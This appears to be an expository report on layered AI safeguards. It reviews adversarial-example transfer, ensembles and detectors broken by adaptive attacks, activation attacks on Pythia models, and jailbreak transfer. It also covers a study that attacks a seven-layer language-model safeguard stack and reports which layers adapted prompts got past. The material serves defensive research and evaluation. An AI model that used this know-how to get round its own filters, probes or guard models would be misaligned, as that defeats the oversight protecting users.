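The input dimension, or nominal dimension, can be far larger than the effective dimension, which is the number of independent ways an attacker's changes affect the layers. For example, enlarging a picture by copying its pixels raises only the nominal dimension if the layers average the copies. Similarly, if the layers share a direction, an attacker may have a million quantities to vary but need only one combination of them.

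A developer would need to know the effective dimension to choose a number of layers. If changes to 1,000 tokens affect the layers in only 20 independent ways, a rule of two filters per dimension would require 40 filters rather than thousands. The nominal dimension can still matter if a larger input allows a larger total change.

In *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) estimated the dimension of the region of images that a network accepts as belonging to a chosen class with at least 50% confidence. They took random flat slices through the 3,072-dimensional space of 32-by-32 colour images and searched each slice for such an image. A flat region and a random slice usually meet if their dimensions add up to at least the dimension of the whole space, so the lowest-dimensional slice in which the search succeeds gives an estimate of the region's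 dimension.

For a standard network trained on CIFAR-10, slices with fewer than 72 dimensions were enough to reach every class. Since the images have 3,072 dimensions, the region for each class had an effective dimension of more than 3,000. Almost none of the images found this way need to look like members of the class. An attacker with no limit on the size of changes would need to control only a few dozen random combinations of pixel values to reach any class.

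Fort and colleagues also averaged the predictions of several independently trained networks and repeated the search. The number of dimensions the slice needed rose roughly in proportion to the number of networks, as long as that number was small. This is the closest result to a direct measurement of linear growth. If each layer used up 70 dimensions and this growth stayed linear, a stack would need about 44 layers to cover all 3,072. But the measured growth was slower than linear in larger groups, and requiring an image to pass the averaged prediction is weaker than requiring it to pass every network separately.

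Later work suggests that how a developer trains a layer can matter more than these totals imply. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, generated images that a network assigned to a class with more than 90% confidence, then measured the number of directions in which those images varied substantially. A standard network's images varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 directions, while real photographs of one class varied in about 10. At 224 by 224 pixels, the figures were more than 130,000 of 150,528 for a standard network's images and about 20 for photographs.

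They then compared 18 networks with different resistance to attacks. The more resistant a network was, the fewer directions its accepted images varied in, down to about 250 for the most resistant. Random starting images also lay further from the accepted regions of the more resistant networks. Salvatore and colleagues explain this by modelling an accepted region as an ellipsoid. In 3,072 dimensions, the average squared distance from a random image to a low-dimensional ellipsoid is about 500, nearly the same as between two random images. For an ellipsoid that extends in every dimension, it falls to about 50.

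This result isn't directly comparable with the earlier study's, although the two seem to conflict. In the earlier study, networks with higher-dimensional regions did better on noisy or otherwise degraded images, but random noise isn't chosen to exploit a weakness. Most of the resistant networks in the later study were trained against deliberate attacks. The studies also measured dimension differently. The later result is more relevant to safeguards, but a correlation across 18 image classifiers can't establish that reducing the dimension of an accepted region would make it safer.

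### Counting degrees of freedom in practice

In the counting argument, each layer is a requirement that reduces the attacker's degrees of freedom. In 2023, the AI researcher Stanislav Fort tested similar arithmetic in two experiments, although neither involved stacked safety layers.

In *Multi-attacks*, Fort (2023) looked for a single change that would make a network give many different images their chosen labels. With 1,000 possible labels, a random change would give any one image its chosen label about once in 1,000 tries. If an image has N distinct regions around it, a change that works for n images should exist as long as N × (1/1,000)ⁿ is at least one. This is the same calculation as for k layers that each pass 0.1% of texts.

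Fort found changes that worked on about 160 images of 224 by 224 pixels at once. If 160 independent layers each let through one random input in 1,000, a random input would pass all of them once in 10⁴⁸⁰ tries, but Fort's search needed only 200 steps. The search had full access to the network, and the changes were large by the usual standards for such attacks.

The number of images appeared to grow with the logarithm of the picture's width rather than in proportion to the number of pixels, so each doubling of the width added about the same number of images. If layers behaved like these requirements, the number needed would grow far more slowly than the input's nominal dimension. However, Fort judged the pattern by eye from a graph, and a longer search might have satisfied more requirements at high resolution.

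The language-model experiment in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (Fort, 2023) is a clearer test because it varied the attacker's freedom and the number of requirements separately. Fort directly changed the activations (the list of numbers that represents each token inside the model) of the first *a* tokens of a text, with no limit on the size of the changes. The goal was to make the model continue with an exact sequence of *t* random tokens. Each extra token in that sequence added a requirement that a random guess would meet about once in 50,000 tries.

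The longest sequence he could force at least half the time followed a simple rule:

t = κa,

where κ is a constant for each model. Controlling twice as many tokens' activations doubled the length of the sequence. Controlling only half of the numbers in each list halved it, and so did requiring the same change to work on two texts at once. This is the linear relationship that counting degrees of freedom predicts.

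| Model | Numbers per token | Output tokens forced per token controlled (κ) | Input bits per output bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 24 | 22 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 70 | 15 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 128 | 16 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | 105 | 25 |
| Phi-1 | 2,048 | 43 | 49 |
| Phi-1.5 | 2,048 | 78 | 27 |

The last column compares the number of bits the attacker could set with the number of output bits the attack controlled. Pythia-70M stores 512 numbers of 16 bits each per token, or 8,192 bits, and choosing one output token from its vocabulary takes about 15.6 bits. If each input bit controlled one output bit, one token's activations could determine about 524 output tokens. They determined 24, so the attacker needed about 22 input bits to control each output bit.

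That ratio stayed between 15 and 25 across the Pythia models, even though the largest has 40 times as many parameters as the smallest. But dimension doesn't explain everything. Pythia-1.4B and Phi-1 have activations of the same dimension, yet an attacker with the same amount of control could force three times as many tokens in Pythia-1.4B. Pythia-2.8B was harder to control than Pythia-1.4B, even though its activations have a higher dimension.

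Fort repeated the test on Pythia-70M by replacing input tokens, as an ordinary user could. Forcing one output token took about eight input tokens. Replacing a token nominally gives the attacker about 524 times less freedom than changing its activations, and the token attack was about 200 times weaker. Counting the attacker's nominal freedom therefore predicted the drop in strength to within a factor of three.

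At this rate of eight input bits per output bit, 20 free tokens would satisfy requirements equivalent to only about six independent layers with pass rates of 1%, compared with the estimate of 47 layers. Ruling out every passing text could take more than six layers, because Fort's search chose one token at a time and never went back, and could have missed texts that met more requirements. The gap between six and 47 may come partly from the limits of the search and partly from an effective dimension below the nominal one, and we can't separate the two with this experiment.

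The models were also small, had no filters around them and had to produce random tokens instead of useful harmful answers. The comparison between tokens and activations still matters for systems that accept more than text, because some models insert images or retrieved documents as activations without first converting them to tokens. In Pythia-70M, full control of one token's activations could offset about 57 independent layers with pass rates of 1%, compared with about 0.3 for one token of text. The real difference would be smaller, since an attacker who uploads a picture can produce only some combinations of activations. Even so, a stack with enough layers for typed requests could have far too few for images.

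## Whether different models share weak points, and whether training can separate them

The protection each extra layer adds depends on how much its weak directions overlap with those of the other layers. Most measurements of that overlap come from image classifiers. An adversarial example made to fool one classifier often fools another that the attacker has never examined, which researchers call transfer.

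### Counting the ways to fool two classifiers

In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017), Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues made the first estimate of how many weak directions two classifiers share. They took handwritten digits from MNIST that a network classified correctly. For each digit, they looked for the largest set of mutually perpendicular changes that each stayed within a fixed size limit and caused a mistake.

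Suppose that moving a digit along the network's gradient, the direction that affects it most, uses only a fraction α of the budget before the network makes a mistake. A full-length change in another direction also works if the cosine of its angle to the gradient is at least α, because it carries the digit just as far along the gradient. The largest number of such directions at right angles to one another is

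min(⌊1/α²⌋, d),

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down and d is the input dimension.

For any set of directions at right angles to each other, the squares of their cosines with the gradient add up to at most 1. If k of these directions each have a cosine of at least α, then kα² is at most 1, so k is at most 1/α². An attacker can reach this limit by rotating a set of k such directions until the gradient points equally along all of them.

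There are 44 such directions if the best change uses 15% of the budget, but only four if it uses half. Making a network twice as hard to fool therefore leaves about a quarter as many directions. The number of directions can't exceed the input dimension. Below that limit, adding pixels gives the attacker more directions only if it makes the network easier to fool within the same budget.

The lemma assumes that the network responds linearly, so Tramèr and colleagues tested the directions they had calculated. With two fully connected networks, an average of 44.28 directions fooled the network they were calculated for, and 24.87 of those also fooled the other. With two convolutional networks, which scan a picture with small filters, the averages were 15.18 and 2.24.

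The second convolutional network thus removed about 85% of the directions. But 63% of random changes drawn from the space that the directions span still fooled it. For the fully connected pair, the figure was 89%. This is probably because a mixture of several directions can align more closely with the gradient than any one of them.

The overlap also appeared in networks that detect malicious Android apps from 1,000 yes-or-no features. The researchers looked for separate groups of at most ten features that would each fool a network when altered. On average they found 42 such groups, of which 22 also fooled a second network. They did not check whether every altered app would still work as malware, which an attacker would need.

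### How far apart the boundaries lie

If two classifiers change their answers at nearly the same place, that would explain why attacks transfer from one to the other. Tramèr and colleagues measured this by moving images of digits in a straight line until each classifier changed its answer. In the direction of an attack, an image had to move an average of 1.64 units to fool the first network, and the second network's boundary was only 0.32 units from the first's.

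Along that line, requiring a digit to fool both networks therefore lengthened the necessary change by at most about 20% on average. The cosine formula for overlapping layers gives an increase of 41% for two equally robust layers with gradients at right angles.

Adversarial training of the second network widened the gap to 0.63 units. The total of about 2.3 was still less than half the attacker's budget of 5. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the defences of the time mostly left the boundaries in place and damaged the gradients an attacker uses to find them. This problem, known as gradient masking, makes a classifier look robust when attacked directly, but attacks developed on another classifier still work against it.

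The models' boundaries were also close together in directions unrelated to an attack, such as from one digit towards a real example of another. This held for most pairings of a neural network and two simpler classifiers, a logistic regression and a support vector machine. But the gaps between boundaries were much larger for attacks made for the support vector machine. Tramèr and colleagues think this was because of how their version of it handled ten classes.

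### Attacks that do not transfer

Two vulnerable classifiers don't always share their weak points. To show this, Tramèr and colleagues trained a linear classifier and a quadratic one, which can also use products of pairs of pixels, to tell 3s from 7s. Both were more than 98% accurate, and over 60% of attacks transferred between them.

They then altered two pixels in the centre of every picture so that their values had opposite signs in every 3 and the same sign in every 7. Neither pixel alone distinguished a 3 from a 7, so the linear classifier ignored them, while the quadratic classifier relied on their product. Small changes still fooled each classifier, but an attack on one no longer worked on the other.

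An attacker could still fool both classifiers by making both changes to the same picture. If the changes are equally long and at right angles, the combined change is only 41% longer than either. A transfer test attacks one classifier and then tries the result on another, but someone attacking a stack looks for one input that gets past every layer. Low transfer therefore doesn't prove that such an input is hard to find.

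### Why classifiers share weak points

Different models may share weak points because of the data they are trained on. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the pictures of 3s and the pictures of 7s, then shifted each picture part of the way towards the other digit's average, without using any classifier. Accuracy fell from above 98% to 39% for the linear classifier, 51% for the quadratic one, 43% for a fully connected network and 76% for a convolutional one. Any classifier that relies on the difference between the averages will be vulnerable to this change, and they found no accurate linear or quadratic classifier that didn't rely on it.

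*DVERGE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) summarises a broader explanation from Ilyas and colleagues. Pictures contain many patterns that predict the right label but that a small change can erase or imitate. Using these fragile patterns makes a network more accurate on ordinary pictures, and networks trained separately on the same pictures tend to learn similar patterns. The difference between the average 3 and the average 7 may be a simple example of such a pattern.

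On this account, two layers with different designs can still be vulnerable to the same changes, because both have learned whichever patterns work best on the data, including fragile ones. Removing the fragile patterns would remove the weakness, but it usually lowers accuracy.

### Shared mistakes in language models

Language models also make many of the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more errors in common, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across companies and architectures.

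Goel, Strüber and colleagues reached a similar conclusion that year in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Two accurate models often agree simply because both are usually right, so the researchers used a similarity measure that adjusts for accuracy. Even after this adjustment, models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. A developer who upgrades two safeguards to stronger models may therefore find that each fails less often but that a larger share of the remaining failures coincide. Both studies used ordinary questions, so neither measures what happens under attack.

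*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) provides more direct evidence. The researchers tested 33 jailbreak methods on 20 open models. Jailbreaks transferred more often between models that represent harmless prompts in similar ways internally, and when they worked strongly on the model they were made for. When the researchers then trained some models to imitate another model's answers to harmless prompts, more jailbreaks transferred. This is good evidence that similarity causes transfer. It also suggests a risk in building a filter by training a small model to imitate the model it protects.

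Image jailbreaks transfer less readily between models. In 2024, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues tested more than 40 vision-language models, which accept pictures as well as text. An image optimised to jailbreak one model almost never worked on another, even if the two shared an image-processing component or underlying language model. Partial transfer occurred only between nearly identical models, such as two versions of one model saved at different points in its training.

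Poor transfer alone does not make vision-language models good partners in a stack if the attacker has full access to every model. When the researchers optimised an image against several models at once, it jailbroke all of them. Poor transfer also failed to stop an attacker with full access in the case of the altered 3s and 7s.

### Three combined defences from 2017

Several groups have tried to build ensembles (sets of models or tests that judge the same input together) whose members fail on different attacks. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) examined three such ensembles and broke all of them with attacks adapted to the defence.

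Feature squeezing runs a classifier on the original picture, on a copy with fewer colours and on a smoothed copy, and raises an alarm if the answers differ too much. Its designers chose the two alterations to complement each other. Reducing the colours removes small changes to many pixels, while smoothing removes large changes to a few. They reported 99.74% accuracy at separating attacked pictures of digits from ordinary ones, but had tested only attacks made without knowledge of the defence. An adaptive attack by He et al. got past it on every picture they tried.

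The second combination uses one general classifier and a set of specialists, each trained on only some of the classes. Its designers expected that an attack might fool a few of these classifiers but not all. He and colleagues again succeeded on every digit, changing each one so that the general classifier and every relevant specialist agreed on the wrong answer.

For the third, He and colleagues combined three detectors that other researchers had designed separately. One examines the picture, another the classifier's internal activations, and the last checks whether those activations are typical of ordinary pictures. Any of the three could reject an input, as in a stack of safeguards.

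The table gives the average length of the changes that He and colleagues' attacks needed.

| Defence and pictures | Change needed without the defence | Change needed with it |
|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing, MNIST | 1.38 | 4.76 |
| Feature squeezing, CIFAR-10 | 0.214 | 0.601 |
| General classifier and specialists, MNIST | 1.38 | 2.50 |
| Three detectors, CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | 0.18 |

The combinations made attacks harder, but often only slightly harder than their best part did alone. On the digits, colour reduction alone raised the necessary change to 3.86, so the full system added only 23%. On CIFAR-10, the attack on colour reduction alone needed a larger change (0.945) than the attack on the whole system. These are the smallest changes that each search found, so smaller ones may exist, and the search against colour reduction was fairly crude.

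We can use the specialists to estimate how much protection a large number of members adds. Each pair of specialists divides the ten digits between them, so every digit has ten relevant specialists, and an attacker must fool eleven classifiers, including the general one. The change needed to do so was 1.81 times as long as for a single classifier. By the cosine formula, about 3.3 layers with gradients at right angles would give the same increase. This comparison is rough because the formula assumes linear layers that are equally hard to fool.

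The three detectors' weak points overlapped very unevenly. The next table shows how often an attack made for one detector also fooled each of the others.

| Attack made for | Fools the picture detector | Fools the activation detector | Fools the typicality detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture detector | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Activation detector | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Typicality detector | 21% | 18% | 100% |

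The typicality detector added almost no protection against attacks made for either of the other two detectors. The weak points of the picture and activation detectors overlapped much less, which is encouraging for a developer who pairs a text classifier with an activation probe. But an attacker who searched against all three detectors needed a change only about 60% longer than for a classifier with no detectors, and people could not see the difference.

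### ATHENA's case for many weak defences

The combinations that He and colleagues tested may have been too small. Meng, Su and colleagues (2020) argued in *ATHENA* that many diverse weak defences could succeed where two or three had failed. Each weak defence is a classifier trained on pictures altered in a particular way, for example by rotation, shifting, compression or noise removal. The researchers built 72 of these classifiers for MNIST and 22 for CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, and combined their answers by voting or averaging.

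Larger ensembles did better against attackers who did not know about the defence. Meng and colleagues drew random ensembles of 2 to 14 members and repeated this five times. Under one strong attack, the error rate of the worst ensemble fell from 50% to 26% as the size increased. Ensembles that mixed different kinds of alteration usually did better than those using only rotations or only shifts. ATHENA also beat adversarial training in most of these tests.

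Meng and colleagues then attacked their own system with full knowledge of it. When they limited changes to 5% of a picture's length, only 7.4% of the attacked pictures fooled the 22-member ensemble. When they raised the limit to 27.5%, the largest they allowed, 71.8% of the pictures fooled it. On average, these pictures fooled 18 of the 22 members.

They argue that the attack is slow and easy to detect. At the largest setting, an attack image took 34 seconds to make, 170 times as long as one made without regard to the defence. With 72 members on MNIST, an image took 610 seconds. A separate detector caught 89.8% of the attacked digits.

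The attack takes more computing, but ten minutes is a weak obstacle to someone who needs only one success. The attack was also simple, building up its changes by targeting one member at a time, so 71.8% is a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve. The extra detector came from the same research as the typicality detector that He and colleagues had already bypassed, and Meng and colleagues did not try to avoid the extra detector in their attack.

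ATHENA also decides by vote, so an attacker can succeed by fooling a little over half of the 22 members. A stack that blocked a picture whenever one member disagreed would require the attacker to fool all 22, but it would also reject many more ordinary pictures.

### Training members to have different weaknesses

A developer can train the members of an ensemble together, instead of collecting existing defences, so that they become vulnerable to different changes. Researchers usually report the result as robust accuracy, the share of pictures an ensemble still classifies correctly when an attacker can change every pixel value by up to ε. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and a common test uses ε = 8/255, or about 0.03.

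DVERGE, the method of Yang and colleagues, directly targets the fragile patterns. For each member, it alters a picture until that member responds to it as it would to a different picture. It then trains the other members to label the altered picture correctly, so they learn not to depend on the same patterns.

This nearly eliminated transfer. In an ensemble of three networks trained on CIFAR-10, only 3% to 6% of the attacks that fooled one member also fooled another. With ADP, an earlier method that encourages members to disagree about the wrong labels, 60% to 70% of attacks transferred. GAL, also an earlier method, pushes the members' gradients apart, but more than 80% of attacks still transferred between two of the three members.

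If those failures were independent, at most 0.36% of the attacks that fool one DVERGE member would fool both of the others. But when Yang and colleagues attacked the ensemble as a whole, its robust accuracy was 2.2%. The table gives results for ensembles of different sizes at ε = 0.03.

| Training method | 3 members | 5 members | 8 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ADP | 0% | 0.1% | 2.5% |
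| GAL | 0% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| DVERGE | 2.2% | 5.2% | 10.7% |
| Adversarial training | 48.2% | 48.5% | 48.9% |
| DVERGE with adversarial training | 44.1% | 42.2% | 40.8% |

These ensembles differ from a stack because they average their members' confidence, so an attacker can succeed by giving one or two members very high confidence in a wrong answer, without fooling all of them. This may explain part of the gap between 0.36% and the ensemble's actual failure rate. Yang and colleagues did not design DVERGE for attackers with full access, and said that its robustness against them was still quite low.

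DVERGE is intended for use against attackers who can't examine the ensemble. Against attacks developed on ordinary networks, its robust accuracy was 51% with three members and 65% with eight, compared with zero for ordinary ensembles. When the attacker instead developed the attacks on a separate ensemble trained with DVERGE, the figures fell to 24% and 32%. Much of the protection therefore depended on the attacker not knowing how the defender had trained the members.

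Diversity also became harder to maintain as the ensemble grew. In one five-member version, most pairs shared few weak points, but 79% of the attacks that fooled one particular member also fooled another.

### Right angles are not enough

*TRS* (2021) explains why gradients at right angles can fail to help, as GAL's poor results suggest, even though the cosine formula makes them look valuable. A gradient describes a network's response only very close to the starting picture. If the gradients of two networks both change direction quickly, they can be at right angles almost everywhere while the networks' boundaries run close together.

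For two networks F and G, *TRS* gives an upper limit on the probability that an attack aiming at a chosen wrong label fools both:

(ξ_F + ξ_G) / (ℓ − εB(1 + √((1 + S)/2)) − βε²).

Here ξ_F and ξ_G are the networks' average losses (a measure of error) on ordinary pictures, and ℓ is the smallest loss that either network assigns to the wrong label before the attack. B is the maximum gradient size, S is the largest cosine between the two networks' gradients at any point, and β limits how fast a gradient can change. The formula applies only when the denominator is positive.

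If S falls from 1 to 0, the factor that multiplies εB falls from 2 to about 1.71. Making identical gradients perpendicular therefore reduces that term by only 15%, while halving their size reduces it by 50%. Smoothness, meaning small gradients that change slowly, can matter more than the angle between the gradients.

During training, the TRS method penalises gradients that line up across models, whether they point in the same or opposite directions, and large gradients anywhere near each training image. The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a 50-step attack.

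| Training method | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Right angles only | 0% | 0% |
| Right angles and small gradients at the training picture | 15.7% | 0.5% |
| DVERGE | 37.1% | 10.5% |
| TRS | 50.5% | 15.1% |

Under a weak, single-step attack at ε = 0.02, the ensemble trained only for right angles had a robust accuracy of 56.1%. With 50 steps, this fell to zero. An attacker who follows the curved boundary can find a way past the ensemble that no measurement at the starting point would reveal.

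TRS did best of the methods in the table, but these results come from its developers. In Yang and colleagues' tests, adversarially trained ensembles had a robust accuracy of 59% to 61% at ε = 0.02, about four times that of TRS.

### Ensembles trained against attacks

Adversarial training makes each network in an ensemble harder to fool, so it reduces the weaknesses instead of spreading them out. *Strength in Numbers* (Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues, 2018) tested whether combining adversarially trained networks gives a further benefit, using pairs of networks on CIFAR-10 and attacks of 500 steps with changes of up to 8/255.

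| System | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Two ordinary networks | 2% |
| One adversarially trained network | 44% |
| One adversarially trained network of about twice the size | 47% |
| Two networks, adversarially trained separately | 47% |
| Two networks, adversarially trained as one system | 52% |

If two networks each failed independently on 56% of pictures, and either one could stop an attack, only 31% of attacks would succeed. The separately trained pair failed on 53%, which makes it equivalent to about 1.1 independent layers. The pair trained as one system was equivalent to about 1.3. These networks average their answers, so a pair in which either network could block an attack might do somewhat better.

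Training the pair together gave a useful gain because the training attacks targeted the whole system. For safeguards, this suggests testing and retraining the full stack against attacks that get past every layer, instead of improving each layer separately.

Adding more members to an ensemble improved robustness very little. Grefenstette and colleagues' strongest attack left a jointly trained ensemble of four with a robust accuracy of 49.7%. Yang and colleagues' adversarially trained ensembles showed the same pattern, gaining only 0.7 percentage points when they grew from three members to eight. Adding DVERGE to adversarial training made the ensembles more accurate on ordinary images but less robust, and the loss of robustness was greater with more members. They attribute this to a network's limited capacity, since learning diverse fragile patterns leaves less room for robust ones.

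The larger gains since then have come from better training of single networks. In 2024, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues reported about 74% robust accuracy on this test in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They studied how robustness grows with model size and training data, and predicted that it would level off near 90%. People also scored about 90% on attacked pictures, partly because some of the changed pictures no longer looked like their original class. The best classifiers get nearly 100% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures right, but a robust classifier still gets about a quarter wrong after changes that most people would barely notice.

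### Ensemble everything everywhere

In 2024, Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed a defence, *Ensemble everything everywhere*, that seemed to reach similar robustness without adversarial training. It gives a network several copies of a picture at different resolutions, with random noise added. It then takes predictions from several depths inside the network and combines them with a rule that stops one or two very confident predictions from deciding the result.

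They reported robust accuracy of 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 for changes of up to 8/255. As a less usual kind of evidence, they also showed that changing a blank picture until the system confidently classified it as a cat gave it cat-like features. Robust classifiers often behave this way, so the defence appeared to rely on patterns that people recognise.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) retested this defence in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*. They repeated the standard evaluation with the released code and got robust accuracy of 62% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100. Attacks adapted to the defence reduced these figures to 11% and 14%. The researchers could not test the larger models behind the 72% claim because those had not been released.

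The defence's random noise and its rule for combining predictions had caused gradient masking, which made it hard to find helpful changes with standard attacks. When Zhang and colleagues built attacks against a version that simply averaged the predictions, those attacks also worked on the original defence.

They also describe a check that could have exposed the problem earlier. An evaluator retrains the last part of the network so that every test picture is certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then runs the original attack. If the attack misses some of these adversarial examples, it is too weak to establish robustness. The attack in the original evaluation found only 60% of them.

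An earlier version of the retest, by some of the same researchers, mistakenly allowed changes ten times as large as it should have, and Fort found the error. The corrected result is still clear, though it is based on 100 test pictures from each collection. Zhang and colleagues also say the multi-resolution idea has other uses, including creating adversarial pictures that transfer to large multimodal models such as GPT-4.

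### What a detector can add

Many early proposals for strengthening a system with a detector failed, even though detecting a bad input seems easier than finding the right answer for it. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detection methods, many of which missed attacks even when the attacker did not know a detector was in use.

Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that a system for detecting such examples can be converted into one that classifies them. Suppose a system classifies ordinary pictures correctly, and either rejects or correctly classifies every version of them within a distance ε. With unlimited computing time, one could turn it into a classifier that never rejects a picture and is equally reliable for changes of up to ε/2.

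The new classifier first runs the original system on the picture. If the system rejects it, the classifier searches for any accepted picture within ε/2 and returns that picture's label. Such a picture must exist, because the unaltered picture is at most ε/2 away. Any picture the search finds is at most ε from the unaltered one, so the system must have labelled it correctly. Conversely, a classifier robust to changes of ε/2 can be turned into a slow detector robust to changes of ε.

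Tramèr used this to check 14 published detectors. The claimed results for twelve of them implied a far more robust classifier than anyone had built. One CIFAR-10 detector was claimed to have 75% robust accuracy for changes of up to 2.9 units, which implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45 units. The best known classifier had 30% at that size. Another detector was claimed to be robust to changes of 8.9 units on MNIST, even though the average digit is much closer than that to a picture of a different digit.

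The theorem doesn't prove these claims false, since a slow classifier might do better than existing fast ones. But Tramèr notes that nobody knows how to gain robustness by using more computing time on each picture, and that most of the detectors had been tested only against attacks not adapted to them. The mathematically guaranteed results available at the time fitted the theorem closely. A classifier with a guaranteed robust accuracy of 39% at 4/255 implies a slow detector with 39% at 8/255, and the best guaranteed detector had reached 37%.

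The theorem covers any system that can reject inputs, including a classifier with a hundred detectors. However many detectors it has, such a system can withstand at most twice the change that the best possible classifier could withstand at the same accuracy. If a developer already had that classifier, the cosine formula implies that the whole system would be equivalent to at most four layers with gradients at right angles. Real classifiers are probably well short of the best possible, so detectors may help more than this in practice.

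The same argument applies to a stack of safeguards. Suppose a stack passes every harmless request and blocks every harmful request, along with every variant within distance ε of a harmful one. If someone alters a request by up to ε/2, we can search within ε/2 of the altered version for a request that the stack passes. If the original was harmless, the search will succeed, because the stack passes the original. If the original was harmful, the search will find nothing, because everything it covers is within ε of the original and is blocked. The search therefore distinguishes altered harmful requests from altered harmless ones. A stack that reliably catches disguised requests would contain a solution to the problem of recognising them, however many simple tests it combines.

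The argument requires a measure of distance in which a detour through a third request is never shorter than the direct route between two requests. The number of tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one request into another meets this condition, but it measures differences in meaning poorly. The argument also counts every blocked harmless request as a failure, so the limit, like the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues, does not apply to a stack that blocks everything unusual.

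## How far a seven-layer language-model stack fails together

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested whether the kinds of safeguards developers put around language models share weaknesses, as many image classifiers do. They attacked seven layers one at a time and then the assembled stack. They published the study in August 2026, and their November revision reversed one important result.

### Three ways to fail together

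Alotaibi and Ahmed argue that "failing together" can mean three different things, and that confusing them has made the subject hard to measure.

Two layers can be vulnerable on the same goals even if no single prompt gets past both. Suppose an attacker has 100 harmful goals, such as getting instructions for a particular crime, and attacks a filter and a probe separately, using different prompts. If the attacker gets past the filter on 70 goals and past the probe on the same 70, the overlap is complete.

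Two layers can also fail on the same input. To measure this, a researcher sends each prompt to both the filter and the probe and counts the prompts that get past both. The correlation in the two-layer formula describes this kind of failure.

A developer most needs to know how often an attacker succeeds against the assembled stack. The attacker needs one prompt that gets past every layer, and some layers may change what the others receive. If the attacker finds such a prompt for 57 of the 100 goals, the attack success rate is 57%, regardless of the results of the separate tests.

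### Seven layers and two models

The table lists the layers in the order in which they act.

| Layer | How it works |
|---|---|
| Likelihood filter | Blocks prompts that contain a stretch of improbable text |
| Token-anomaly filter | Blocks prompts whose tokens look statistically unusual |
| Middle probe | Reads the target model's activations halfway through the network |
| Early probe | Reads the activations nearer the start of the network |
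| Guard model | Checks the prompt and the answer with a separate 8-billion-parameter classifier |
| Refusal-priming prompt | Adds instructions that encourage the target to refuse |
| Perturbation aggregator | Has the target answer four slightly garbled copies of the prompt, then returns an answer that agrees with the majority on whether to refuse |

Alotaibi and Ahmed set the thresholds of the filters and probes to block about 1% of a separate set of ordinary instructions. The stack protected two open models with about 7 billion parameters each. Vicuna-7B is only weakly trained to refuse harmful requests, while Llama-2-7b-chat refuses them much more readily.

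The researchers took 100 harmful goals from one benchmark and, for each goal, ran an automated search that adapted a prompt to the defence in place. They ran each search three times with different random seeds, which gave 300 attempts against each layer. They also ran it three times against each model without safeguards. The searches against defended models started from the prompts produced by the undefended searches, so they had more chances to succeed. A separate language model graded whether each answer was harmful.

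The table gives the results for Vicuna. The refusal-priming prompt and the perturbation aggregator don't block prompts, so they have no block rates.

| Layer | Plain harmful prompts blocked | Adapted prompts blocked | Attack success rate with this layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 74% |
| Likelihood filter | 0% | 0% | 72% |
| Token-anomaly filter | 0% | 0% | 74% |
| Middle probe | 89% | 0% | 73% |
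| Early probe | 21% | 0% | 75% |
| Guard model | 98% | 96% | 3% |
| Refusal-priming prompt | – | – | 75% |
| Perturbation aggregator | – | – | 65% |

Only the guard model greatly reduced the attack success rate. The perturbation aggregator reduced it a little, and the other five layers left it within the margin of error of the rate with no safeguards.

How well a layer worked depended heavily on the attack. The likelihood filter blocked all 100 prompts that ended in one fixed string of improbable text, but none of the 100 fluent prompts the search had adapted. The middle probe caught most plain harmful prompts but none of the adapted ones. The early probe was partly detecting topic, since it separated two collections of harmless text better than it separated harmful prompts from harmless ones.

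Other defences have done just as badly against adaptive attackers. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (*The Attacker Moves Second*, 2025) retested 12 published defences and achieved attack success rates above 90% against most of them, although the original papers had reported rates near zero for the majority.

### Two attacks on the same undefended model

An attacker may reach the same goals past two layers only because those goals are easy. To measure how much overlap this produces, Alotaibi and Ahmed used their three attack runs on Vicuna without safeguards. For each pair of runs, they calculated the correlation between the goals reached. The correlations were 0.658, 0.637 and 0.564, with an average of 0.620.

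Only a correlation clearly above this baseline would suggest a weakness specific to a pair of safeguards. The 15 pairs that don't include the guard model had correlations between 0.488 and 0.646. Five exceeded 0.620, by at most 0.026. The baseline correlations differ from each other by as much as 0.094, so none of the pairs is clearly above the baseline. The two probes, which read the same network and learned from the same data, had the highest correlation.

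This comparison works only if each search uses its own random numbers. If two searches share random numbers and neither layer blocks anything, both searches follow the same path, and the layers seem to fail together only because they faced the same attack. An earlier version of the work had this flaw.

Much of the correlation comes from some goals being harder than others. When Alotaibi and Ahmed adjusted for how often the undefended attack reached each goal, the average correlation for the 15 pairs fell from 0.585 to 0.171. They also fitted a model in which the layers share only the difficulty of each goal, and it predicted a correlation of 0.487, or 83% of the observed value.

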